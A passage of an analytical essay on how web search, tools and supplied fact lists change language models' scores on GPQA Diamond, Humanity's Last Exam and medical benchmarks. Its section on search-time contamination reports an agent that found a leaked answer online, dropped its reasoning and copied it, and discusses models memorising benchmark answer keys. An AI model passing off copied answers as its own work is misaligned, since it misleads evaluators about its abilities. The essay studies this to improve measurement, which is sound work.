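| Later QwQ-32B | Diamond | Right answers | Change from closed-book |
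|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 64.1% | 127 | |
| One search before reasoning | 64.6% | 128 | +1 |
| Search-o1 | 67.2% | 133 | +6 |
| WebThinker | 68.7% | 136 | +9 |
| WebThinker after training | 70.7% | 140 | +13 |

Search-o1's gain fell from 11 questions to 6 as the closed-book score rose. Five of those six were in chemistry, one in biology and none in physics. A model that already answers more questions correctly has fewer left for search to fix, although the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance.

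The model in the last row was trained on pairs of its own attempts at other problems. The training favoured correct attempts and, among those, ones with fewer searches or shorter reasoning. This could improve the model's reasoning as well as its searching, so we can't attribute the whole gain of 13 questions to search without the trained model's closed-book score, which the paper doesn't report.

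In another of the paper's tests, the system ran without the tool that follows links and searches repeatedly. This version scored 63.6%, with one fewer correct answer than the closed-book model. It apparently still had a simpler form of search, because it scored far above the closed-book model on tests of web research. If it had also received the training, training alone didn't produce the gain.

Using a stronger model without search raised the score more than giving QwQ any of these tools. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 74.2% without search in the same experiments, answering seven more questions correctly than QwQ did in its best result with search.

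Besides web search, Wu, Zhu and Liu (2025) let their system, Agentic Reasoning, run code and store its reasoning as a graph linking related facts. On Diamond it scored 88.1% in physics, 58.3% in chemistry and 79.6% in biology, or about 73% overall. Wu and colleagues don't name the underlying model or include a closed-book run in their results, so we can't tell from them what the tools added.

Wu et al. (2025) report in the conference version of *Agentic Reasoning* that they used DeepSeek-R1. If the earlier scores also came from R1, the tools made no visible difference. In the WebThinker experiments, R1 without tools scored 90.7%, 57.0% and 84.2% in the three subjects, about two more right answers in total than in the earlier results. Because this comparison is between two teams' results, different prompts could hide a moderate gain or loss from the tools.

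### Which subjects gained from search

On Diamond, Search-o1 gained 2.3 points over closed-book QwQ in physics, 7.5 in chemistry and 10.5 in biology. The gains of o1 over GPT-4o were in the opposite order, largest in physics and smallest in biology. This pattern fits the idea that physics questions depend more on inference, and chemistry and biology questions more on facts.

The Search-o1 paper allows a closer comparison because it also tested Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size from the same company. Without search, QwQ answered 25 more Diamond questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B, with 16 of them in physics, six in chemistry and three in biology. Search then added two in physics, seven in chemistry and two in biology. Switching to a reasoning model helped far more than search in physics, but about as much in chemistry.

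The pattern doesn't hold on the larger extended set, where search helped more in physics than in chemistry.

| QwQ-32B-Preview, extended set | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 61.7% | 36.9% | 61.0% | 51.8% |
| One search before reasoning | 64.3% | 38.3% | 66.7% | 54.6% |
| Search-o1 | 68.7% | 40.7% | 69.5% | 57.9% |

Search-o1 gained 7.0 points in physics and 3.8 in chemistry. Its gain was largest in biology on both sets, but on Diamond that gain was just two questions, so the results don't show which subject benefits most from search.

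The scores are better evidence that search helps QwQ at all. Overall, QwQ answered 33 more of the 546 questions correctly with search. That gain of about 6 points is twice its standard error if we treat the scores as separate samples. A single search before reasoning produced 15 of the 33.

Search helped only slightly more on the extended set than on Diamond, even though the extended set lacks Diamond's filter against easily searched questions. For QwQ, at least, the filter doesn't seem to have hidden a large benefit from search.

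### The comparison with human experts

Li, Dong and colleagues report that Search-o1 scored 57.9% overall on the extended set, higher than human physicists (39.9%), chemists (48.9%) and biologists (37.2%). However, the experts' scores include questions outside their own fields, where they did little better than the 34% average for non-experts. Physicists, for example, scored 31.6% on the chemistry questions.

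Physicists scored 57.9% on questions in their own field, chemists 72.6% and biologists 68.9%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 227 physics, 214 chemistry and 105 biology questions. If those counts are right, experts answering only questions in their own fields would score about 66% overall, well above Search-o1.

Search-o1 beat the physicists in physics by 11 points, but QwQ had already beaten them without search. In biology, Search-o1 roughly tied with the biologists. In chemistry, search only narrowed QwQ's gap with the chemists from 36 points to 32.

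### Missing facts, checks or extra reasoning

Search could have raised QwQ's scores in several ways. It may have supplied facts the model had never stored, or confirmed facts it had stored only weakly and might otherwise have dropped. It may also have helped because each search made the model stop, state the information it needed and reason about the problem again in a separate pass. Only the first explanation would mean that QwQ lacked the facts.

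Search-o1 also tests its system on six sets of factual questions, such as whether two bands formed in the same city. Those results show how the system performs when facts really are missing.

| | Qwen2.5-32B, closed-book | QwQ-32B-Preview, closed-book | QwQ with Search-o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (average exact matches) | 31% | 31% | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5% | 58.1% | 63.6% |

On the factual questions, the reasoning model did no better than the ordinary one, while search added about 15 points. On Diamond, the reasoning model scored 12.6 points higher than the ordinary one, and search added only 5.5. A broken search system is therefore unlikely to explain the small gain on Diamond, though it was a serious possibility in GPT-4's 2023 trial. QwQ probably lacked fewer of the facts it needed on Diamond than on the factual questions, or had more trouble using them. But search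 may also have helped less on Diamond because a specialist reaction is much harder to find than the answers to the factual questions, many of which are on Wikipedia.

By the formula for K and R, QwQ solved about 44% of Diamond without guessing closed-book, and 52% with Search-o1. If the searches had found every missing fact, poor inference would account for the remaining 48%. The searches almost certainly missed some facts, so the share due to poor inference is probably lower.

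Search also seemed to help with competition mathematics, which requires few obscure facts. Search-o1 raised QwQ's MATH-500 score by 3.2 points, and Lyu and colleagues found gains of 2 to 3 points with a single search. These gains could come from worked solutions on the web, extra reasoning, or chance.

A search can precede a right answer without contributing to it, as in a run the Search-o1 paper prints from another mathematics competition. The question concerned the tangent of 2,023 times an angle. QwQ's search returned a formula that builds up the answer one multiple at a time. QwQ abandoned it as impractical to apply 2,023 times, then found a pattern in small cases and answered correctly.

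A simple control would be to run Search-o1 as usual but answer every query with the message that the search found nothing helpful. If the score still rose from 58.1% to about 63%, the web pages couldn't be the cause. The gain would have to come from the pauses and the prompt, or from the closed-book answers used when a run failed to finish. But this control would leave out the extra reasoning in the condensing pass. To include it, the experimenter could have QwQ write each note from memory. A gain in that version would point to better recall or more thinking.

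Neither control shows whether a search gave QwQ a new fact or confirmed one it already knew. To test this, the experimenter could ask QwQ for its best guess before each search and compare it with the page. If the guesses were usually right, the searches mostly confirmed what QwQ knew, but if they were usually wrong and QwQ went on to use the correct facts, the searches supplied facts it lacked. The Search-o1 paper reports no tests of these kinds.

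It would also help to know how well a model searches when the problem itself is easy. *GSM-Agent* (2025) tests this by removing the information needed to solve grade-school mathematics problems and having the model find it with search tools. An experimenter could similarly take GPQA questions that QwQ reliably solves and move a measured value from each question into one of thousands of documents. If QwQ found the values and still solved the problems, poor searching would be a less likely explanation for its failures on the remaining questions.

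## The strongest current models with and without search

QwQ-32B-Preview missed 83 GPQA Diamond questions without search, and had a net gain of 11 when it could search while reasoning. The leading models of 2026 miss about ten without search, so the same experiment on them could show little improvement.

### Scores above 95%

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from February 2026, had the highest Diamond score as of 1 September on *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the model-testing company Vals AI's results page. It scored 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 95.20% and xAI's Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. Twenty-six models scored above 90%.

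Some of these scores include half a correct answer, probably because Vals AI averages the results of two prompts. One is an instruction to reason step by step, and the other adds five worked examples. Neither mentions search or code, so these appear to be closed-book scores.

The ranking no longer shows which model is stronger. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 shares seventh place with 93.43%, only four questions behind first place. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning the best scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish good models. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it as a legacy evaluation. GPQA is also absent from thezvi's list of the benchmarks in OpenAI's November launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its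 Head Gets Dumb*. The September table may therefore remain the last broad comparison.

Models reached this level largely by reasoning from memory. Vals AI ran some of them with thinking on and off. Thinking raised Grok 4 Fast's score from 62.1% to 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 85.9%, with Opus writing about five times as much text. Grok's 23-point gain is far larger than the 5 to 9 points from the better search methods of 2025. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5 points lower with thinking on, but it wrote about 6,300 tokens per question in both modes, so the setting evidently didn't change how much it reasoned.

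### Nine wrong answers

Gemini made only nine errors, so search could add at most 4.5 points to its score. In a question-by-question comparison, search would have to fix at least six of those errors to show an improvement at the 95% level, provided it made no right answers wrong. If it made one right answer wrong, it would have to fix at least eight errors, and if it made two wrong, fixing all nine would not be enough.

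Comparing one tester's search score with another's closed-book score would add more noise. Epoch AI compared published Diamond scores for eight models with its own runs and found that the published scores ranged from 2.7 points below its own to 2.8 points above. None of the differences was statistically significant, but 2.8 points is more than half of the maximum gain that search could give Gemini.

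Some of the nine answers counted as errors may be correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged 6 of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed. On these questions, weak models answered almost at random, while strong models tended to agree on an option that the answer key marks as wrong. Either the key is wrong or the option is a convincing wrong answer. The audit doesn't establish which, because it treats GPQA's keys as correct on the grounds that only specialists could judge them. On one flagged question, strong models prefer the option to study every form a molecule can take but give priority to those most likely to be active in the body. This is advice about research strategy, so a search may not settle why the question writer preferred a different option.

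0dev's *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken* gives a much higher figure, but it deserves less weight because it is a second-hand summary. It reports that up to 12% of the questions in GPQA, MMLU-Pro and a third benchmark have formatting errors, wrong answer keys or several valid answers, and that the best models reach about 98% on cleaned versions. It also attributes a ceiling of 92–93% on Diamond to these flaws, but eleven models in the September table have already passed that ceiling.

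A 12% rate of wrong answer keys on Diamond would be hard to reconcile with current scores. With 24 wrong keys, a model that always gave the true answer would match the key on only 174 questions, but Gemini matched it on 189. Either Diamond has far fewer wrong keys, or the models have learned some of the wrong answers from copies of the benchmark.

Wrong answer keys also change what a gain from search would mean. On a question with a wrong key, a model gets credit for finding a copy of the key but not for finding the correct answer. If a model rose from 95% to 100% with search, contamination would be a more likely explanation than better information.

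### More room on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a larger collection of very hard academic questions contributed by experts around the world. Many require a short written answer rather than a choice among four options, so guessing adds little to the score. GPQA's team used skilled people with browsers to identify the hardest questions, while HLE's organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could answer. An HLE question could therefore qualify because it depended on a fact that no model had stored, although the organisers also wanted questions that a quick search would not answer.

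Several groups have tested individual systems on HLE with and without tools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, cite scores for xAI's Grok 4 with and without web access. They also tested Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for web research, on 149 medical questions from HLE. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents really search, covers three other models, including ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

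| System | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 points | Web access |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 9.4 points | Web search |
| Seed 2.0, right at least once in four attempts | 50.2% | 58.2% | 8.0 points | Web search and code |

On the same measure as Seed 2.0, Kimi K2.6 gained 9.0 points and MiniMax M2.5 gained 5.8. These three models could also run Python, which helps with calculation rather than missing facts, so we can't attribute their gains to search alone. Grok 4 may have had tools besides the web. Only the Tongyi comparison clearly isolates search, and its gain of 14 questions is about twice its standard error if we treat the two scores as separate samples.

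These gains on HLE are mostly larger than the 5.5 points that Search-o1 added on Diamond, but the models also had more wrong answers to fix. Tools reduced the number of wrong answers on HLE by 18% for Grok 4, 11% for Tongyi and 16% for Seed 2.0. Search-o1 reduced QwQ's wrong answers on Diamond by 13%. By this measure, search helped about equally on the two exams, although the models and tools differed and QwQ's gain could be due to chance.

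Grok 4 already scores so high on Diamond that a gain from search would be hard to detect. Vals AI's table lists it at 88.1%, which means it misses about 23 questions. If web access removed 18% of those errors, as it did on HLE, Grok 4 would gain four questions, or 2 points, which equals the standard error in Epoch AI's run of the model.

Artificial Analysis now lists the full HLE as a legacy test, as it does GPQA, and has replaced it with HLE-Diamond, a selection of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions that models answer without tools. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 led HLE-Diamond in November, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

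It would be useful to test models on the new selection with search on and off. If search helped much more on the knowledge half, that would support using gains from search as a measure of factual difficulty. Similar gains on both halves would suggest that search also helps in other ways, or that the division into reasoning and knowledge is unreliable.

### When the search finds the question

Search-time contamination happens when an agent's search turns up the exam question or its answer. Wang and colleagues studied it on six sets of medical questions, mainly with Tongyi DeepResearch, because they could inspect its queries, the pages it opened and its reasoning. In one run, the agent found the answer on a homework-help site, dropped its own reasoning and copied the answer.

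They looked for three kinds of leak. The mildest is a search result that links to the benchmark, for example on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI datasets. They found these by matching web addresses to known patterns. A more serious leak is a page with the wording of the question but no answer, which they detected by measuring the longest stretch of text the page shares with the question. The worst is a page with both the question and the answer, which they detected by using another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as a judge. Compared with human labels on one of the sets, this last method found 83% of the leaked answers and flagged nothing incorrectly.

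Leaked answers greatly increased the agent's accuracy. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, its provisional answers were correct 8% of the time at the step where it found a leaked answer and 90% of the time afterwards. The 8% somewhat understates what the agent knew, because steps without a provisional answer count as wrong.

The agent found leaked answers to 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, but to only 3 of the 149 HLE questions.

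Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on HLE. This figure matches the difference between the agent's overall HLE score, 24.8%, and its 20.8% on questions where no link to the benchmark appeared. The comparison assumes that questions with and without such links are equally hard. That is doubtful, since on two of the other sets the agent did worse on the questions where links appeared. Harder questions may lead to longer searches, which are more likely to turn up a link.

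The three leaked answers give a firmer limit. The agent got all three questions right, but if it had missed them without the leaks, it would still have answered 34 of the 149 questions correctly, or 22.8%. The detected leaks therefore added at most 2 points, and at least 11 of the 14 questions gained from search need another explanation.

Leaked answers also raise scores less when the model can already answer correctly without search. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Similarly, a leading model could find many leaked answers to Diamond questions and gain only a few points, most of them on questions where the answer key is doubtful or the problem is unusually hard.

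Wang and colleagues did not test GPQA, but Lyu and colleagues ran a small check on its main set. Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.3% with unfiltered passages from Google, and 31.9% after a filter removed passages with a 13-word overlap with the question. The unfiltered passages had raised the model's closed-book score by 15 questions, and filtering reduced that gain by 6. A difference of six questions could easily be chance, and the filter may also have removed legitimate textbook passages that happen to share a phrase with the question.

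Llama received passages from a single search, while an agent that searches repeatedly and follows links has more chances to find a copy of the question. GPQA's questions are not hard to find online. Vals AI, for instance, shows the energy-gap question and its four options, but not the answer, in its example prompts. Wang and colleagues recommend having all agents search the same closed collection of documents, so that testers can control what the agents find.

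### Looking for a fact or checking a guess

Even without leaks, a model may be using the web to check an answer it already has. *LiveBrowseComp* tested for this on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that normally require long web searches. Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts.

For every model tested, the key information in more than half of the search queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a page it had read, and the proportion rose as the search went on. When a search did return evidence for the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

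In another test, the agents searched a fixed collection from which the researchers had removed every document that supported the right answer, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. Six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they answered without searching.

The researchers conclude that bad results led the agents away from answers they could have given from memory. That is plausible, but an agent that finds no support for its guess may also decline to give it. On GPQA, a model can still pick the likeliest of the four options, so a failed search should do less harm. Retrieval can still do harm there, though, and Llama 3.3 70B lost 18 questions when it was given retrieved passages.

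To test search when models can't rely on memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the preceding 90 days. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the models scored 28% to 43%, which was 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's. The models therefore seem to have done better on BrowseComp partly because they already knew some of the answers or could guess where to look.

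The same could be true of search on GPQA, but the 90-day method is hard to apply to graduate science questions because most of the facts needed to answer them have been in textbooks for decades.

### How much a gain from live search proves

Search can raise a model's score by supplying facts the model lacked, but the gain can also come from leaked answers, confirmed guesses, code and extra reasoning. Incomplete searches and misleading pages reduce the gain. It can therefore overstate or understate how much of the questions' difficulty comes from missing facts.

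Tools raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points on BrowseComp but only 5.8 on HLE. The BrowseComp gain shows that its search works, and any leaked answers or use of code would have added to the HLE gain. A lack of facts it could easily find online was therefore probably not its main problem on HLE, although it may have needed facts that are not online or that it didn't know to look for.

The best evidence that search can supply missing facts on expert questions comes from MedXpertQA, another of the medical sets. Turning on search raised Tongyi DeepResearch's score from 28.5% to 40.6%. A gain of 12 points on 2,450 questions is far too large to be chance. The agent found leaked answers to only 23 of the questions, which could account for less than 1 point. Some of the remaining 11 points may come from checking doubtful facts or from worked solutions to similar problems, but a good part probably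 comes from facts the model was missing.

A leading model can no longer show a comparable gain on Diamond, because 12 more points would put its score above 100%. Weaker models still have room to improve on GPQA, and experimenters can avoid both leaks and failed searches by giving these models the relevant facts directly.

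## Supplying the facts directly

Li and colleagues, who created the SciReas suite, ran an experiment without search. Their method, KRUX (Knowledge & Reasoning Utilization Exams), collects general facts from a strong model's reasoning about a question and gives them to a weaker model along with the question.

### From one model's reasoning to another's prompt

Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 answer the question and write out its reasoning. They then gave it back that reasoning and told it to list every separate fact, definition or mechanism as a general sentence, without details specific to the question. They gave the weaker model this list along with the question. They ran each test five times, with the list in a different random order, and averaged the scores.

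In their conference slides, Li and colleagues use the example of an engineering question that asks why an AC motor on a variable-frequency supply also needs a variable voltage. One fact on the list is that induction motors work best at a constant ratio of voltage to frequency. The solver still has to connect this fact with R1's answer that varying the voltage avoids saturation.

A list that contained the answer would spoil the experiment, so the researchers read the lists from 300 samples of reasoning. They report that no list referred to an answer option by its letter or revealed the final answer.

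### Two gains that add up

Li and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on R1's long solutions to mathematics and science problems. They then tested the original and trained models on the GPQA main set, with and without R1's facts.

| GPQA main set | Without facts | With R1's facts | Gain from the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.1% | 43.6% | 15.4 points |
| Llama after reasoning training | 39.4% | 54.7% | 15.3 points |
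| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3% | 47.2% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 after reasoning training | 40.8% | 54.5% | 13.7 points |

For Llama, the facts alone added 15.4 points and training alone added 11.3. Together they added 26.6, almost exactly the sum. For Qwen, the facts alone added 11.9 points and training alone added 5.5. Together they added 19.2, slightly more than the sum.

Training and R1's lists of facts each helped at least as much when combined as they did alone. This suggests that training didn't mainly teach the models the listed facts, and that the lists didn't mainly supply the reasoning.

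The gains from the facts are too large to be chance. They are 4.9 times the standard error for Llama and 3.7 times for Qwen, if we treat the scores as separate samples. Llama's gain from training is also clear, but Qwen's is only 1.7 times its standard error. The same Llama model had gained only 2.5 points on these questions when given passages ranked by a search engine instead of R1's facts.

Li and colleagues emphasise that the original models with facts beat the trained models without them by at least 10% in relative terms. On GPQA, the lead is about 4 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen, but its size depends on the training data. Qwen trained on the same amount of material from NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron collection scored 44.2% without facts, only 3 points below the original model with them.

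On LabBench, the set of practical biology tasks, supplying the facts added about 9 points to each model's score, while reasoning training added 1.5 points for Qwen and 3 for Llama. Reasoning training therefore seems to matter more on GPQA than on LabBench, although LabBench scores are noisy because a task with only 33 questions makes up a third of the total.

### A model's own facts

To test whether a longer prompt or any list of relevant statements would help regardless of its content, Li and colleagues gave each original model a list that R1 had extracted from the model's own reasoning. Llama's score rose from 28.1% to 29.1% and Qwen's fell from 35.3% to 34.2%, so a list alone doesn't produce the gain. The result also suggests that R1 wasn't adding useful knowledge while extracting the facts.

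In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, a model's own facts did help, but the model had written them with reasoning turned on and was then given them with reasoning turned off. Llama and Qwen, by contrast, had written their facts in an ordinary chain of thought and could produce them again without the list.

The paper reports the same scores for the trained models without facts and with their own facts, apparently from the same runs. This makes little difference for Qwen, which scores 40.6% without facts in another table.

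### Training on mathematics alone

The trained models had studied solutions to science problems, so they may have learned new facts as well as better reasoning. To separate the two, Li and colleagues trained other copies only on mathematics problems. Without facts in the prompt, Llama rose to 36.2% on GPQA and Qwen to 39.5%. These gains of 8.0 and 4.2 points are about 70% and 75% of the gains from the combined training, although Qwen's could be due to chance. With R1's facts in the prompt, both models came within a point of the versions that had also studied science.

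Some GPQA questions need mathematical facts, which the mathematics training may have taught the models. The researchers tested this with the multiple-choice questions they had made from the facts in the trained models' reasoning. Qwen answered 72.3% correctly before training and 73.0% after, while Llama answered 70.9% before and 68.9% after. On average, the training had not taught the models these facts.

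This test can't rule out that a few new facts were decisive. It is also imprecise, since the trained models got more than a quarter of the questions wrong even though each question came from a statement in their own reasoning. Probably some of the statements were false or some of the questions were badly written.

The researchers then gave the original models lists of the facts from the trained models' reasoning. If the original models had stored these facts but weren't recalling them, the lists should help.

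| Source of the facts given to the original model | GPQA | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its own reasoning | 34.2% | 59.0% |
| Qwen, mathematics-trained version's reasoning | 36.9% | 63.7% |
| Llama, its own reasoning | 29.1% | 47.7% |
| Llama, mathematics-trained version's reasoning | 29.7% | 53.9% |

Facts from the trained versions helped more in every case. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

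### Better recall or better inference?

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker on GPQA than on MMLU Pro. GPQA scores rose by only 2.7 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama, and both differences could be due to chance. Scores on 1,400 MMLU Pro questions rose by 4.6 and 6.2 points.

The mathematics-trained models outscored the originals when each had its own facts. Giving the originals the trained versions' facts closed more than half of that gap on MMLU Pro for both Qwen and Llama. On GPQA, it closed about half of the gap for Qwen but less than a tenth for Llama. Most of Llama's GPQA gain from mathematics training evidently did not come from the listed facts.

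Training on mathematics may also have improved the models' ability to draw inferences. Li and colleagues consider only new knowledge and better recall as explanations for the gains. But when the original and mathematics-trained models were given the same facts from R1, the mathematics-trained versions scored higher, by 10 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen.

The K × R formula gives a rough estimate of both effects. Suppose R1's lists contain every fact a question needs, so that K = 1 with a list. Mathematics training then raised R from 0.25 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.30 to 0.38 for Qwen. It also raised K without a list, from 0.17 to 0.39 for Llama and from 0.46 to 0.51 for Qwen. But Llama's original score is so close to chance that its starting K could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.4, so the improvement in inference is clearer than that in recall.

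If mathematics training improved the recall of scientific facts in general, it should also help on questions without numbers. SciReas-Pro, the team's set of questions on which extra effort had helped o3-mini or o4-mini, includes 88 of these. After mathematics training, Qwen answered one more of them correctly and Llama answered no more than before. After science training, Qwen answered ten more correctly and Llama two more. This is evidence against a broad improvement in recall, although 88 questions are too few to rule one out.

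### Recall in other experiments

Evidence that reasoning improves recall is stronger on purely factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues split 1,000 SimpleQA questions into simple ones and complex ones, which were labeled as needing several steps or some reasoning. If turning reasoning on helped by breaking questions into steps, it should have helped more with the complex questions. They found no sign of this, though only about a tenth of the questions were complex and the margins of error were wide.

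*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares reasoning models with ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models scored up to 13 points higher on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and up to 24 points higher on MedConceptsQA, which covers medical codes. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary model often tries to recall the answer directly, while a reasoning model works through broader categories until it reaches the right one. Guiding ordinary models through the categories corrected many of their wrong answers but changed little for the reasoning models.

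Looking up a code this way resembles inference, because each category narrows the options for the next. But the solver doesn't derive the code from general principles, and the method only works if the code is stored.

Training on mathematics is probably not the best way to improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* argues that models with the usual training in mathematics and programming don't reason about factual questions as well as they could. Further training on factual questions improved their recall.

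If reasoning training improves recall, a gain from it doesn't prove that a question requires difficult inference. R1's list of facts can help a model that never learned them, but it can also help one that has stored them and hasn't thought of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results with R1's facts can't separate these two cases.

### Lists that point to the answer

The main objection to KRUX is that R1 chooses the facts by solving the problem. For GPQA's energy-gap question, a list that includes the relation between a state's lifetime and its energy would reveal which relation to use, even though it would not contain the answer.

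Li and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say the lists narrow the solver's search and may exaggerate the benefit of recall, so they treat the result as an upper bound.

Some lists also nearly reveal the answer. One GPQA question about a gene therapy asks which of four structures is not involved, and Li and colleagues print the lists for it. R1's nine statements cover all four structures and describe two of them as unrelated to, or not directly involved in, the process that the therapy alters. A solver with no knowledge of biology could rule out the other two and have a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

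If R1's lists let Llama rule out two options on about 64% of the questions, guessing between the other two would account for Llama's entire 15.4-point gain. The paper doesn't report how often the lists do this.

Qwen's own list for the same question ends with the statement that the therapy does not involve one specific structure of the four. This answers the question, although the instruction was to extract only general facts and the researchers reported finding no leaked answers.

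Giving a model its own facts doesn't detect this kind of leak. If a list contains Qwen's answer, Qwen will probably choose that answer again and score the same. But if R1's list contains R1's answer, a weaker model can copy it and score higher. The control can show that R1 added nothing while extracting facts, but it can't show that R1's own lists leave out its conclusions.

Still, the lists can't reveal the answer to most questions. An earlier version of R1 scored above 70% on Diamond, whereas Llama reached only 43.6% on the main set with R1's facts. Reasoning training then added another 11 points, which would be unlikely if the lists already contained most of the reasoning. Shuffling the statements also removed any information about the order of steps, which matters in chemical synthesis.

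The gain doesn't depend on R1's wording, either. Li and colleagues repeated the extraction with two other models, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash. With all three extractors, the original and trained versions of Llama and Qwen scored 7 to 18 points higher when given R1's facts than when given their own. But R1's reasoning still determined which facts were available to extract.

### Mixing in facts from other questions

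To address the objection, Li and colleagues ran a further test on MMLU Pro. They mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions in the same subject and shuffled the combined list. They argue that if the lists mainly contained the steps for solving a particular question, the extra facts should have greatly reduced the gain.

| MMLU Pro | Own facts | R1's facts | R1's facts mixed with others |
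|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5 after reasoning training | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.7% | 60.5% | 58.1% |
| Llama after reasoning training | 63.8% | 72.7% | 69.1% |

Across all eight original and trained models, the average gain over the models' own facts fell from 8.5 points to 5.6. The models kept about two-thirds of the gain, so they could often find useful facts among less relevant ones. This partly answers the claim that R1 had made all the choices, but picking from the facts for six questions is still much easier than picking from a textbook.

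The test doesn't address leaks, because the question's own facts were still in the prompt. On the gene-therapy question, facts from other biology questions would probably not mention the same four structures, so a solver could find the revealing statements by looking for the options' names. The test also wasn't run on GPQA, where R1's facts had produced larger gains.

A stricter test would remove every statement that mentions an answer option. If most of the 15-point gain remained, leaks would be an unlikely explanation.

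Experimenters could test how much the choice of facts matters by giving Llama the facts for one chemistry question, then for ten, and finally for all 183 in the main set. If the gain disappeared as the list grew, choosing the right facts would be a large part of the difficulty, although Llama might also have trouble using such a long prompt. Giving it only the other questions' facts would show how much general background helps.

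### Larger models

Both models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for larger ones. Newer models of similar size may also depend less on R1's facts. When the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the same mixture of mathematics and science, it scored 50.9% without being given any facts, within 4 points of the older trained models with R1's facts.

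Larger models still fail to recall some facts they have stored, so a list could help them. Calderon and colleagues found that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11–12% of the encyclopaedia facts even with thinking on. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. In Google's Gemma 3 family, poor recall accounted for a larger share of errors in larger models.

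R1's mistakes would matter more in a test of stronger models, because a solver better than R1 might answer a question correctly alone but get it wrong after reading a false statement from R1. Repeating the experiment with the leading models of 2026 would require a source at least as strong as they are and questions they still get wrong. Only about ten such questions are left on Diamond.
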